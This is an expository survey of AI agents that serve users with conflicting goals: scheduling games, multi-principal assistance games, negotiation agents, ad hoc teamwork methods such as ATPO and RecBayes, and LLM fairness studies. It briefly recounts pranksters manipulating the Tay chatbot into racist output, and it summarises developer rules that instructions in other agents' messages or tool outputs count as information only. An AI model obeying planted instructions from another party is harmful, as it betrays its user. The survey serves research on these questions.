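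If the agents in the scheduling game are faithful, make no individual mistakes and use their users' scales, only the collective term is left. The best average payoff is 4, from slot 1, and the average in the mixed equilibrium is about 1.8. The users can lose up to 2.2 each on average if collective capability is 0, and up to 1.1 if it is one half. Better cooperation can't give both users their favourite slot, which would raise the average to 4.5. That half-point difference is due to the conflict between the users themselves.

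Sourbut and colleagues tested these relationships in randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time, holding the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games for each setting, most with about ten outcomes. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to coordination being easier when there are few outcomes. Random games may not resemble tasks like scheduling or selling, so alignment may not matter more than capability for real assistants.

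Some of the measures are hard to estimate only from agents' behavior. In a further test with 100 random games of various sizes, alignment was much easier to infer than capability. Agents with a fixed level of skill may never produce the better or worse outcomes needed for comparison, and watching them only together reveals little about how well each would do alone.

The model leaves out how users choose their agents. Ben might deploy a stubborn agent because he expects Ana's to give way, and Ana might do the same for the same reason.

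### One agent with several users

Ana and Ben could avoid a mismatch by sharing a single agent, which would book one slot for both. But the agent would have to learn what each of them wants, and each might have a reason to mislead it.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot tries to maximise one person's payoff but has to learn what that person wants. The two share a goal, so the person has no reason to deceive the robot. In a multi-principal assistance game, the robot maximises a welfare function of everyone's payoffs, such as the sum, but each person still wants the best result for themselves.

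Suppose the shared agent asks Ana and Ben for their payoffs and adds them. If Ben says slot 2 is worth 6 to him instead of 4, its total rises from 7 to 9 and beats slot 1. The lie gets Ben a payoff of 4 instead of 3. It would also work if the agent used mutual advantage, because the smaller advantage would be 1/2 for slot 1 and 3/5 for slot 2. Ana can exaggerate too, which may leave the agent with very little accurate information about either user's payoffs. Users with separate, loyal agents have no such reason to lie to them, which is another argument for loyalty.

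The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that this problem is hard to avoid. A procedure is straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Fickinger and colleagues apply his theorem to robots that learn from several people's demonstrations. If people care little about the demonstrations themselves, every straightforward procedure without randomness either limits the possible outcomes to two or lets one person decide. Straightforward procedures that use randomness can only mix these two types, with the person in charge choosing among lotteries.

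The scheduling game has only two slots, so it allows a rule under which neither Ana nor Ben can gain by lying: book slot 1 unless both prefer slot 2. The rule ignores how strongly each user prefers a slot. With a third slot, even a rule that ignores this could be open to manipulation unless one user had the final say.

People can also mislead a robot through their demonstrations. Suppose a robot copies the average of two people's demonstrations. If one person wants it to spend 50 per cent of its time cleaning, and the other spends 20 per cent of their demonstration cleaning, the first can bring the average to 50 by cleaning for 80 per cent of theirs. Fickinger and colleagues tested this kind of exaggeration in a small grid world, where a robot learned a single set of preferences from two simulated people. The second simulated person did best by being honest when the first liked a feature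 that the second also liked, but did better with a misleading route when the first liked a feature that the second did not care about.

In a second paper that year, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a person can calculate such a demonstration quickly, so designers can't count on manipulation being too difficult. The paper gives the real example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. In less than a day, a group of pranksters taught it to make racist comments, partly by feeding it extreme messages.

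The proposed remedy is to learn from work that matters to the people who do it. In the second paper's model, a person's payoff is:

β × payoff from their own demonstration + payoff from the robot's later actions

If β is 0, the demonstration serves only to influence the robot, so a user loses nothing by exaggerating. As β rises, a user loses more by lying. The paper proves that when rewards are whole numbers no higher than M, every procedure is straightforward once β exceeds M. Someone who falsely claimed to love cleaning would have to do so much of it that the lie would not be worthwhile.

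A smaller β can still help. In a vote among three people with three options, one third of the possible preferences let a voter manipulate the result when β is 0, but only one ninth do when β is 1. For a similar comparison, the first paper reports a smaller improvement of one ninth in total. The remedy suits people who demonstrate a job they would do anyway, but it offers little to Ana and Ben, who only tell an agent which slot they like.

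Even honest users can be hard to serve. The first paper also considers a robot that repeatedly picks from a set of options after watching people choose their favourites. With one perfectly rational person, the robot can learn the best option and then stop making mistakes. With several people, its losses can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds, because their choices may not show which option is best for the group. If Ana picks slot 1 and Ben picks slot 2, for example, the robot can't tell from this which slot has the higher total value for them both. The paper offers a method that encourages people to reveal how they rank all the options. With M options, the best possible welfare is then at most √(M log M) times what the robot achieves, up to a constant factor.

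Human agents sometimes face the same conflict, and the law in common-law countries deals with it mainly by requiring consent. An estate agent who represents both the buyer and the seller of a house is a dual agent. The duty of loyalty generally forbids this unless both clients know about it and agree. Even then, the agent must treat both fairly and usually may not tell the seller the most the buyer would pay, or tell the buyer the least the seller would accept. The clients get a simpler sale but lose a negotiator on their side, and some American states ban dual agency in house sales. By this standard, Ben's agent may also serve Ana, but only if both have agreed.

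### Agents that negotiate purchases

Companies already use language-model agents in negotiations. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers. On the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu, the FishBargain system bargains for individual sellers. Each tool serves one side of a sale, so a negotiation between two such agents would raise the same question about teams as the scheduling game.

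*When LLM Agents Negotiate* tests language-model agents with private information in supply-chain bargaining that can last several rounds. The agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and, before subtracting the cost of delay, captured 95.4 per cent of the first-best surplus (the most the two sides could have gained together). But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a theoretical benchmark in which the parties update their beliefs rationally.

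The agents avoided the worst outcome in the scheduling game, where both users get nothing, but their slowness could still hurt both users. If each extra round cut the gains by 5 per cent, the additional 1.73 rounds would cut them by about 8 per cent.

These figures can't show whose interests an agent served. In the example with limits of $100 and $60, a sale at $61, $80 or $99 captures the whole surplus, so a buyer's agent that bargained hard would get the same score as one that gave away the buyer's entire gain. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because two loyal agents may agree when both users gain, but two agents that try only to close a deal would agree too.

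Consumers have particular reason to care how the gain is divided, because they may face a business with a better agent. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) introduces a benchmark for negotiations and transactions between agents in consumer markets. According to the paper, few studies had systematically examined how consumers' agents negotiate with those of businesses, or how the agents' capabilities affect the outcome. Unequal skill makes an agent's loyalty harder to judge, because a buyer who pays too much may have a loyal agent that bargains badly.

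An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing only the agent's instructions and keeping the same model and sale. One buyer's agent would be told to get the lowest price, and another to maximise both sides' total gain. If they paid similar prices and revealed the buyer's maximum price equally often, the instruction to favour the buyer would have had little effect. Repeating the test with different models as the seller's agent would show how much the result depended on that agent's skill.

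### Developers' rules on users and other agents

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. If Claude negotiates for one person with an agent that represents someone else, the other agent is not a principal, even if it is another copy of Claude. Two copies of Claude on opposite sides of a sale are therefore not meant to treat each other as teammates.

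Anthropic wants Claude to care about the people on the other side of a negotiation. Claude should be honest and considerate towards them, but should not represent their interests. An honest agent doesn't have to volunteer everything it knows, so a buyer's agent could decline to reveal the buyer's limit, but it should not give a false one.

The document does not quantify this consideration. In the scheduling game, an agent that adds weighted payoffs would prefer slot 1 for Ben only if it weighted Ana's payoff more than half as much as his. Developers who all want considerate agents could therefore build agents that choose differently, like the partners who gave C different weights.

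OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. The model may pursue only goals that follow from instructions with authority over it. An agent that Ben asked to protect his calendar would therefore not be allowed to maximise his and Ana's total payoff instead, unless Ben asked it to.

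OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) applies the same principle on a much larger scale. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society would mean deciding moral questions for everyone.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should still consider the plausible preferences of third parties when it interprets an instruction, and favour actions that cause little disruption to people other than the user. If Ben's request were vague, his agent could reasonably assume that he did not want to inconvenience Ana for a trivial benefit. Both companies put the user first and give outsiders some consideration, but Anthropic presents this consideration as care for the other party, while OpenAI ties it more closely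 to the user's instructions and the side effects of carrying them out.

The two companies also limit what one agent can make another do. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in another party's messages as information, not as commands. Claude should be courteous to agents that are courteous to it, and may become suspicious of those that act with ill intent. Under the Model Spec, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default. If Ana's agent sent the message "Book slot 1" through a tool, Ben's agent could consider it a proposal but would not have to obey. This protects Ben from manipulation, but it also means that one agent cannot solve the scheduling problem by giving the other an order.

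These documents describe intended behaviour, and both companies acknowledge that their models do not always match it. OpenAI has also revised its document since the 2025 version. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that covered teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, along with some smaller edits. The notes list no changes to the guidance on relations between agents.

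Under the Model Spec, a model that acts autonomously must agree with its user on the scope of its task, which covers the goals it may pursue, how it should handle trade-offs and when it must stop to ask. Ben could specify slot 2 as his first choice and slot 1 as an acceptable second, while Ana specified the reverse. Each agent would then have its user's exact preferences. But if the agents named their slots at the same time, they would choose different ones, and if both then switched to their second choice, their slots would still differ.

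## Inferring the team's task from teammates' behaviour

Ana's and Ben's agents named their slots at the same moment, so neither could learn from the other's choice. Many joint tasks last long enough for an agent to watch its partners and adjust. Computer scientists study this problem as ad hoc teamwork. An ad hoc agent has to work out how to help teammates it has never worked with and had no chance to plan with beforehand.

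### Task, teammates and plan

Melo and Sardinha (2015), in *Ad hoc teamwork by learning teammates’ task*, divide ad hoc teamwork into identifying the task, identifying how the teammates approach it, and planning one's own actions. In their example, two software agents assemble computer packages for a company. One specialises in monitors and has to buy a screen panel, while the other specialises in desktop computers and has to buy a motherboard. Shipping costs less if both parts come from the same supplier. If one agent crashes, a general-purpose agent takes over and must find out which of the two it is replacing and which supplier the remaining agent uses before deciding what to order.

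In most earlier research, the agent was told the task and did not have to identify it. Melo and Sardinha represent a task as a game in which the agents' combined actions determine a single payoff that each of them receives. To identify the task, the agent must work out which of several possible payoff tables, each representing a candidate goal, the team is using.

The three parts are hard to separate, because the agent has to assume something about its teammate before it can infer the team's task. For example, an order for a motherboard is evidence about the task only if the agent has some idea of what a teammate would order under each possible task.

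### Updating beliefs over a library of tasks

According to Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, the dominant way to identify teammates is to update beliefs with Bayes' rule, and the same rule works for tasks. The agent starts with a library, a list of tasks the team might be doing, and gives each a probability. After every observation it recalculates:

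new probability of a task = (old probability × chance of the observation under that task) / (sum of these products over all tasks)

In an invented example, the library contains tasks A and B, which are equally probable at first. At each step the teammate moves left or right. The chance of a left move is 0.8 if the task is A and 0.4 if it is B.

After one left move, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for B, so A has a probability of 2/3. Each left move doubles the odds of A, so a second raises its probability to 4/5 and a third to 8/9. A right move divides the odds of A by three, since its chance is 0.2 under A and 0.6 under B.

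### ATPO, step by step

The agent in this example can see every move. In *Making Friends in the Dark*, Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2023) developed ATPO, a method for agents that never see their teammates' actions and see only part of their surroundings. In one of their test problems, a robot helps a human in an abandoned power plant. The human may be exploring three uncharted rooms or clearing toxic waste from two others, and the robot has to work out which from its limited observations, without receiving any reward during play that would indicate whether it is helping.

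ATPO works as follows:

1. Before the agent joins the team, its designers build a model of each task k. The model gives the probability P_k(y | x, a) that state x of the environment turns into state y after the agent's action a, with the teammates' behaviour built in. It also gives the probability O_k(z | y, a) that the agent then observes z, and a reward. A planning algorithm computes a good policy π_k for each model.
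2. During play, the agent keeps a separate belief b_k(x) for each task, which is the probability that the environment is in state x if the task is k.
3. After taking action a and observing z, the agent calculates how strongly each task predicted that observation: L_k = Σ b_k(x) × P_k(y | x, a) × O_k(z | y, a), summed over all x and y.
4. It multiplies the old probability of each task by L_k and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These are the new task probabilities, p(k).
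5. It updates each belief b_k in the same way, by giving more weight to the states that fit the observation.
6. It chooses action a with probability Σ p(k) × π_k(a | b_k), so each task's policy influences the choice in proportion to the task's probability.

Ribeiro and colleagues' formula for step 4 also includes the probability of the agent's own action. That probability is the same for every task, so it cancels out.

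Step 6 can make the agent choose the wrong move more often than if it always followed the policy for the more probable task. Suppose the agent gives A a probability of 8/9 and the two policies call for different moves. It will make A's move 8/9 of the time and B's move 1/9 of the time. If its probabilities are accurate, it will choose the right move with probability (8/9)² + (1/9)², or about 80 per cent, whereas always making A's move would be right 89 per cent of the time. An agent that is still unsure can also switch between the two plans from one step to the next.

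### Tests of ATPO

Ribeiro and colleagues tested ATPO on 70 models from 11 domains. In most domains, two agents had to reach certain places on a map. Others involved catching moving prey, securing a power plant or cooking in Overcooked. Each trial used a model chosen at random from the library, and each agent played 32 trials per domain.

The researchers scored ATPO on a scale from 0, for an agent that moves at random, to 100 per cent, for one that knows the task, the teammate's behaviour and the full state. They also tested an agent that, at each step, followed a policy chosen at random from the library. The table shows that agent's average rewards, converted to the same scale, for seven of the domains.

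| Domain | What differs between the models | ATPO | Random policy from the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Task | 89.9% | 37.9% |
| Pursuit | Task | 87.0% | 42.2% |
| Pursuit | Teammate | 96.4% | 91.2% |
| Pursuit | Both | 89.2% | 21.0% |
| Pentagon map | Task | 92.8% | 72.5% |
| MIT map | Task | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Overcooked | Teammate | 83.9% | 87.0% |

ATPO scored at least 83.9 per cent in every domain. But as the last column shows, a random choice from the library worked about as well on the MIT map and in Overcooked, so those results provide little evidence about inference. In gridworld and in the pursuit games where the task varied, choosing at random more than halved the score. The pursuit results also suggest that mistaking the task can lower the score more than mistaking the teammate's style.

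On average, the correct task became the most probable one after 5 steps. Its probability reached about 70 per cent after 10 steps and 90 per cent after 20, in games that lasted 50 to 85 steps. In the hardest domains, the correct task took 10 to 15 steps to become the most probable. When the researchers enlarged the gridworld library from 2 models to 32, performance gradually fell but stayed above 70 per cent.

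These tests made ATPO's task easier in one respect, because the library always contained the model that generated the trial, including an accurate description of how the teammate behaved.

### RecBayes and larger environments

ATPO also needs an explicit table of states. The largest domain had 4,831 states, and computing a policy for one of its models took almost 12 hours on average. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tables with a neural network. The agent first practises with each known combination of team and task, learns a policy for it, and records its own actions and observations. The researchers label these records and train a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, to recognise the combination. When the agent joins a team, it weights its policies as before, but uses the network's probabilities instead of ATPO's calculation.

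They tested RecBayes in a foraging game and a prey-hunting game, with up to 970,200 states. The agent saw only a 5 × 5 area around itself. A relative score of 1 meant finishing as fast as the team's original member, and 0 meant finishing as slowly as an agent that moved at random. One version of RecBayes scored at least 0.90 in 10 of 12 settings, and another did so in 11. The three scores below 0.90 all came from settings where the agent had to identify the task.

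The relative scores look better than the step counts they are based on. The next table gives the average number of steps that the model-free reinforcement learning version of RecBayes needed when only the task was unknown.

| Game and grid | Original teammate | Same kind of agent, told the task | RecBayes | Random agent | RecBayes's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 7 × 7 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 13.0 | 222.6 | 0.97 |
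| Hunting, 7 × 7 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 21.4 | 270.7 | 0.95 |
| Foraging, 10 × 10 | 9.3 | 33.7 | 66.5 | 411.8 | 0.86 |
| Hunting, 10 × 10 | 12.1 | 17.5 | 78.7 | 457.7 | 0.85 |

RecBayes can take twice as long as the original teammate and still score 0.97, because the score compares it with a random agent, which is very slow. In the larger hunting game, RecBayes took more than four times as long as an agent that knew the task, although the times varied widely between trials. The network eventually identified the correct task, and it recognised tasks more easily than teams. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that being unsure of the task does more harm than being unsure of the team.

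A "task" in these games was an assignment of directions. For example, one agent had to approach an apple from the north and another from the south. Teammates with different assignments all wanted the apple, so RecBayes mostly had to recognise which convention they were following. The same method would work for telling apart two rankings of outcomes, as long as they led to different behaviour, but the experiments did not test this.

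### When the true task is not in the library

In the invented example, the teammate might instead be doing a third task, C, which is missing from the library and gives a left move a probability of 0.7. A typical run of ten moves then has seven to the left and three to the right. The left moves multiply the odds in favour of A by 2⁷ = 128, and the right moves divide them by 3³ = 27. The odds are then about 4.7 to 1, so the agent gives A a probability of 83 per cent. After thirty moves in the same proportion, it is 99 per cent sure of A and does its part of that task while the teammate works on C.

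The agent calculates correctly, but Bayes' rule compares the tasks in the library only with each other, and A predicts C's behaviour better than B does. Any unlisted task with a left rate above about 61 per cent will lead the agent to A, and a lower rate will lead it to B. High confidence shows that one listed task fits much better than the others, but all of them may still fit poorly.

The agent could check directly how well a task fits the moves it has seen. After 70 left moves in 100, the odds in favour of A over B are more than five million to one, but if the task really were A, 70 or fewer left moves would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. A simple safeguard is to add an unknown task to the candidates and treat every left rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely under it. If all three candidates start with a probability of 1/3, the unknown task is still at 32 per cent after 30 typical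 moves and reaches 66 per cent only after 100. This safeguard is slow, and it doesn't include a policy for the unknown task. The agent can use it to decide when to ask its teammate or act cautiously, but not to work out its own part of C.

ATPO and RecBayes have no such entry, and their probabilities always add up to 1 over the known tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues explicitly restrict RecBayes to teams and tasks the agent has met before. An earlier paper on ATPO, *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2022), proves a limit on how much the agent can lose while learning, compared with an agent that uses any fixed mixture of the policies in the library. The proof assumes that the true task is listed, so the limit does not apply when every policy in the library is wrong.

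### Teammates who have not agreed on a plan

These methods also assume that the teammates have already settled on one task. ATPO treats all of them as a single "meta-agent" with one policy and one reward. The agent in the example might instead have two teammates who move equally often, one doing A and the other doing B. A typical run of 100 moves then contains 60 left moves and 40 right moves, which makes the agent over 90 per cent sure that the team is doing B when half of it is doing A. Tracking each teammate separately would reveal the disagreement, but the agent would still need a way to decide whom to join, which methods for identifying the task do not provide.

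Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) address part of this problem in *Too many cooks*. Their agents share a recipe and a reward in kitchens inspired by Overcooked, but haven't agreed on who will do what. To make a salad, one agent could chop the tomato while another chops the lettuce, or both could work on the same ingredient. The agents cannot communicate, so each has to infer what the others intend while they do the same.

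The method, Bayesian Delegation, applies Bayes' rule to allocations of agents to subtasks. With two agents and two subtasks there are four allocations, including the two in which both agents do the same thing. Allocations that the agents can finish sooner start with a higher probability, and those whose subtasks cannot yet begin start at zero. Each agent then updates these probabilities from what everyone does, using this rule:

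likelihood of an action ∝ exp(β × Q)

Q is the action's value for completing the subtask. β describes how reliably the agent expects others to choose good actions. At β = 0 the agent expects them to act at random, and when β is large it expects them to choose the best action nearly every time.

Each agent bases this inference only on what an outside observer could see, not on its private knowledge of its own plans. This helps the agents' beliefs converge, because they all work from the same evidence. At every step, each agent selects the most probable allocation of subtasks. If it has a subtask to itself, it predicts the others' movements and plans around them. If it shares a subtask, it finds a good joint plan as if a central planner controlled everyone involved, then carries out its own part. This is very close to team reasoning as Gold and Sugden describe it, applied to a subtask.

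Pairs of these agents finished in 35.3 steps on average. Pairs that never updated their initial beliefs took 37.6 steps, while pairs that updated but started with all allocations equally probable took 50.4. With three agents, the corresponding averages were 34.5, 41.3 and 56.8. Starting with a sensible assumption about who would do what therefore helped more than watching the others, though watching helped more in the larger team than in pairs. Pairs that never shared a subtask took 71.6 steps. Wang and colleagues also report that their agents worked better than the alternatives with unfamiliar types of partner, and made inferences similar to those of human observers.

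Bayesian Delegation can resolve uncertainty about roles because everyone is cooking the same dish. If one cook wanted a salad and the other wanted plain chopped tomatoes, both might start by chopping tomatoes. The agents would explain everything they saw as some division of labour within the salad recipe, since they consider no other possibilities.

### Goals, skill and ambiguous first moves

An agent can also misread a partner whose task is in the library, because different combinations of goal and skill can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a teammate who follows Wang and colleagues' rule can go left or right. One possible teammate values left half a point more than right and chooses carefully, with β = 1.39. Another values left a whole point more but chooses less carefully, with β = 0.69. In both cases β times the difference is about 0.69, so both go left two thirds of the time, and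 the agent cannot tell them apart however often it watches this choice.

Other choices might distinguish the two teammates. Carelessness should affect everything the second teammate does, while the first should be reliable when more is at stake. To use such evidence, the agent's library needs a separate entry for each combination of goal and skill, so four goals and three levels of skill require twelve entries. The library grows further if the agent must also allow for hidden human reward terms, such as a liking for tomatoes. The 2022 version of ATPO avoided separate entries for skill by assuming that teammates follow an optimal policy for their task. An agent that assumes this will tend to treat a clumsy attempt at one goal as a competent attempt at another.

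A teammate's motives can be as hard to infer from behaviour as their skill. In a football example from Mirsky and colleagues, a forward who dribbles towards the net instead of passing may want a goal bonus or may have seen a good chance for the team.

A teammate's early actions can be uninformative even if the agent knows how skilled the teammate is. If two possible destinations both lie to the north, the first steps north are equally likely under either and leave the probabilities unchanged. The agent loses time if it waits for the paths to divide, but may commit to the wrong one if it acts at once. ATPO took an average of 20 steps to reach 90 per cent confidence, which is harmless in a game where the agent can turn back. In the concert game, both partners may have bought their tickets before the agent can see its partner's choice.

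### Cooperation under heterogeneous goals

In the work described so far, agents share a common reward, so an agent that knows the task is right to join in. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, remove the common reward, so an agent also has to work out whether there is anything to cooperate on. They compare this to sharing a journey with a friend, which makes sense only if you're both going the same way.

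In their setting there is a list of possible goals, such as collecting apples or collecting oranges. Each goal has a fixed reward, and each agent receives either that reward or nothing, depending on whether the goal is one of its own. An agent can achieve some goals alone and others only with help. The goals that need help always pay more. Each agent also displays a cue, a noisy signal of which goals it has. A goal is worth pursuing if:

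it is one of the agent's own goals AND (a teammate shares it OR the agent can achieve it alone)

The teammate may share all, some or none of the agent's goals. The agent can go wrong in three ways. It can pursue goals that would earn it nothing. It can cooperate too readily, pursuing a goal that needs help nobody will give. Or it can cooperate too little, settling for less when a partner was available.

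The researchers adapted two games. In cooperative reaching, each corner of a grid is worth 1 or 0 to each agent, and an agent can collect the reward only if both go to the same corner. The centre gives 0.2 to an agent that goes there alone, and agents cannot leave a corner or the centre once they reach it. An agent should therefore try for a corner it values whenever it thinks the other agent is more than 20 per cent likely to join it there. In level-based foraging, agents collect three kinds of fruit, some of which take two agents to pick.

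Their method, GRILL, separates choosing a goal from carrying it out. This works because the best way to reach an apple is the same for everyone, whereas the decision to go for the apple depends on who else wants it. Training has two stages:

1. The researchers record simple scripted agents pursuing various goals and cut the records into short segments. One network assigns a label to each segment, and others learn to predict the actions and the final observation from that label. Nobody tells the networks what the goals are. The researchers keep only the network that predicts actions, which can now carry out any labelled goal.
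2. The agent learns by reinforcement learning which label to choose in each situation, given its surroundings and the teammate's cue.

A variant called GRILL-M also learns to predict the teammate's actions, and uses what it learns to choose goals.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues compared these agents with three others. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with nothing designed specifically to handle teammates. LIAM adds a network that predicts what the teammate will do, and OMG adds one that predicts the teammate's subgoal. The researchers trained each method 20 times and tested each trained agent for 1,000 games in each of the three situations.

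When at least some goals overlapped in cooperative reaching, all the methods did about as well as an agent that knew everyone's goals. When none overlapped, they did considerably worse because they kept going to corners where nobody would join them. PPO did worst, choosing the correct tile less than 30 per cent of the time. GRILL earned the most overall but made the same mistake.

GRILL had a much larger advantage in foraging. It pursued worthwhile goals more than 90 per cent of the time in all three situations, never went for fruit it had no use for, and almost never waited for help that would not come. The other three methods made all three kinds of mistake. But when goals overlapped, GRILL cooperated too little, and was slightly worse at this than the other methods.

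GRILL-M's advantage over GRILL also depended heavily on how clear the cue was. In foraging, GRILL-M earned only 5.5 per cent more when the cue was fairly clear, but 95.2 per cent more when it was very noisy and 142.6 per cent more when the researchers removed it. Inferring goals from behaviour is therefore most valuable when partners give little direct information about their goals. The experiments covered only one teammate at a time and games in which the agent could see everything.

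The study comes closer to a real mismatch of goals than ATPO or RecBayes, but it leaves out the hardest kind, in which teammates prefer different shared goals, as in the game Bach or Stravinsky. Each shared goal gives both agents the same reward, so apart from differences in distance they agree on which is best. The agent also ignores its teammate's payoff, so it would never help to pick an orange it didn't want. It learns when a joint plan serves its own interests rather than what the team as a whole should do.

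### Language models as observers of teammates

Language models have learned a lot about what people want, so they could in principle recognise goals that designers did not include in a library. Two studies from 2025 used them only to choose from a given list.

Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *RECOLLAB*, asked GPT-5 to identify partners in Overcooked. They trained five types of partner by adding different rewards, for instance for picking up plates or delivering soup. After 20 steps of a 400-step game, a program summarised the partner's behaviour in words. GPT-5 compared this summary with a description of each type and chose one, and the agent switched to the policy that suited that type. In the version called RECOLLAB, the prompt also included five similar cases from earlier games.

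| | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: GPT-5 with descriptions only | 66% | 39% | 35% |
| Accuracy: RECOLLAB | 92% | 77% | 96% |
| Accuracy: logistic regression | 96% | 69% | 81% |
| Reward: RECOLLAB | 120.8 | 181.6 | 146.4 |
| Reward: logistic regression | 129.6 | 200.8 | 140.0 |
| Reward: never switching policy | 45.6 | 189.6 | 44.0 |
| Reward: agent told the type | 188.0 | 272.0 | 188.0 |

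Descriptions alone were not enough to identify a partner's type, partly because some types behaved alike. Adding earlier cases helped a great deal, but logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did about as well with the same features. In Asymmetric Advantage, RECOLLAB recognised partners most accurately but still earned slightly less than an agent that never switched. Knowing the partner's type is of limited use if the agent switches too late or if its occasional errors do a lot of damage. Timing also mattered in Coordination Ring, where accuracy was close to chance after 5 steps and nearly perfect after 20.

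Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025), in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, used a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, to predict a household's next task from a list. All the agents already knew the current task, such as making breakfast. A second program corrected predictions that did not fit the household's habits. The agent could then prepare for both tasks together, for example by fetching things for lunch while it was at the fridge for eggs. Without these predictions, the team needed about 1.3 times as many steps.

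One example shows how a wrong guess about the goal can undo a partner's work. The person was working from home, but the uncorrected model predicted that someone would need to pack a bag. The phone belonged on the desk in the home office, but packing the bag meant putting it inside. The correcting program would have removed the bag from the list, and such corrections accounted for most of the improvement in the tests. Without corrections or careful prompting, the team took 1.21 times as many steps as with both, and corrections alone reduced this to 1.05. The "human" in these experiments was a program with fixed preferences, so its habits were easier to learn than a real person's would be.

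## Whether language-model agents resolve goal differences by talking

An agent needs time to infer a partner's goal from the partner's moves, and it can only recognise goals it has already considered. Agents built on language models can also ask their partners what their goals are. How much asking helps depends on whether the agents start with different team goals and whether they act on what they say.

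### Total payoff or equality

As in the experiments with people, many games do not show whether a model is pursuing the highest total or equality. For this reason, the main results of *GT-HarmBench* report only how often models maximise the total. Allocating indivisible goods separates the two goals more clearly. In an example from *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025), Person 1 values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25.

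| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Payoffs | Total | Smaller payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80, 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | 110 | 45 |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35, 35 | 70 | 35 |

Someone who wants the highest total payoff chooses the first division, and someone who wants the smaller payoff to be as high as possible chooses the second. The third is perfectly equal but wastes a good.

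Hosseini and Khanna asked four models from 2024 to propose fair divisions, and compared their answers with human answers from an earlier study. In a problem with exactly one perfectly equal division, 32.6 per cent of people proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did.

The result changed when the models could choose a division from a list. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70 per cent of the time in all but one. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 almost never picked it. The models' explanations suggest that the result changed because, when they had to construct a division, they handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued each highly, which rarely produces equality. The divisions GPT-4o and Claude proposed were therefore a poor guide to what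 they judged fair.

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) put 20 newer models in charge of a simulated workforce. Each model assigned questions and mathematics problems, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. The researchers measured fairness by how evenly the model spread the tasks, where 1 meant every worker got the same number. Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by their cost, and longer answers cost more.

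| Who assigned the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.637 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.483 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.415 | 44.3 |
| A rule favouring the most efficient workers | 0.250 | 122.2 |
| A rule favouring workers with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation, meaning here that they put group output ahead of equality. The figures only partly support this. A simple rule for maximising output reached 122, but no model passed 70. GPT-5 was less fair and less efficient than Kimi K2, so a preference for output cannot explain its choices. The researchers found that models like GPT-5 relied more on workers' initial ratings than on how well they had done. An allocator can therefore produce inequality by misjudging who is productive, whatever its goal.

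### Models as players

The models in these studies mostly divided things among others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) examined three recent models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, when their own payoffs were at stake. Each model completed 15 one-off choice tasks, such as dividing money between itself and someone else, and played three games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule it knew. The paper uses these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two and an environmental outcome. Its method accounts for short-sighted planning and random errors to avoid counting them as preferences.

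In the choice tasks, all three models weighted their own payoff and the other party's about equally, as a team reasoner who adds payoffs would. But in the games, they gave their partner's payoff almost no weight. The gap between the payoffs had little influence in either setting.

In one of the games, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but more than one to the pair, for example 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. A player who maximizes the pair's total payoff contributes everything, while a player who maximizes only its own payoff contributes nothing. Someone who had seen only a model's answers in the choice tasks would expect it to contribute everything, but it might contribute nothing. In the other two games, selfish play often left the partner well off too, so the two kinds of player were harder to tell apart.

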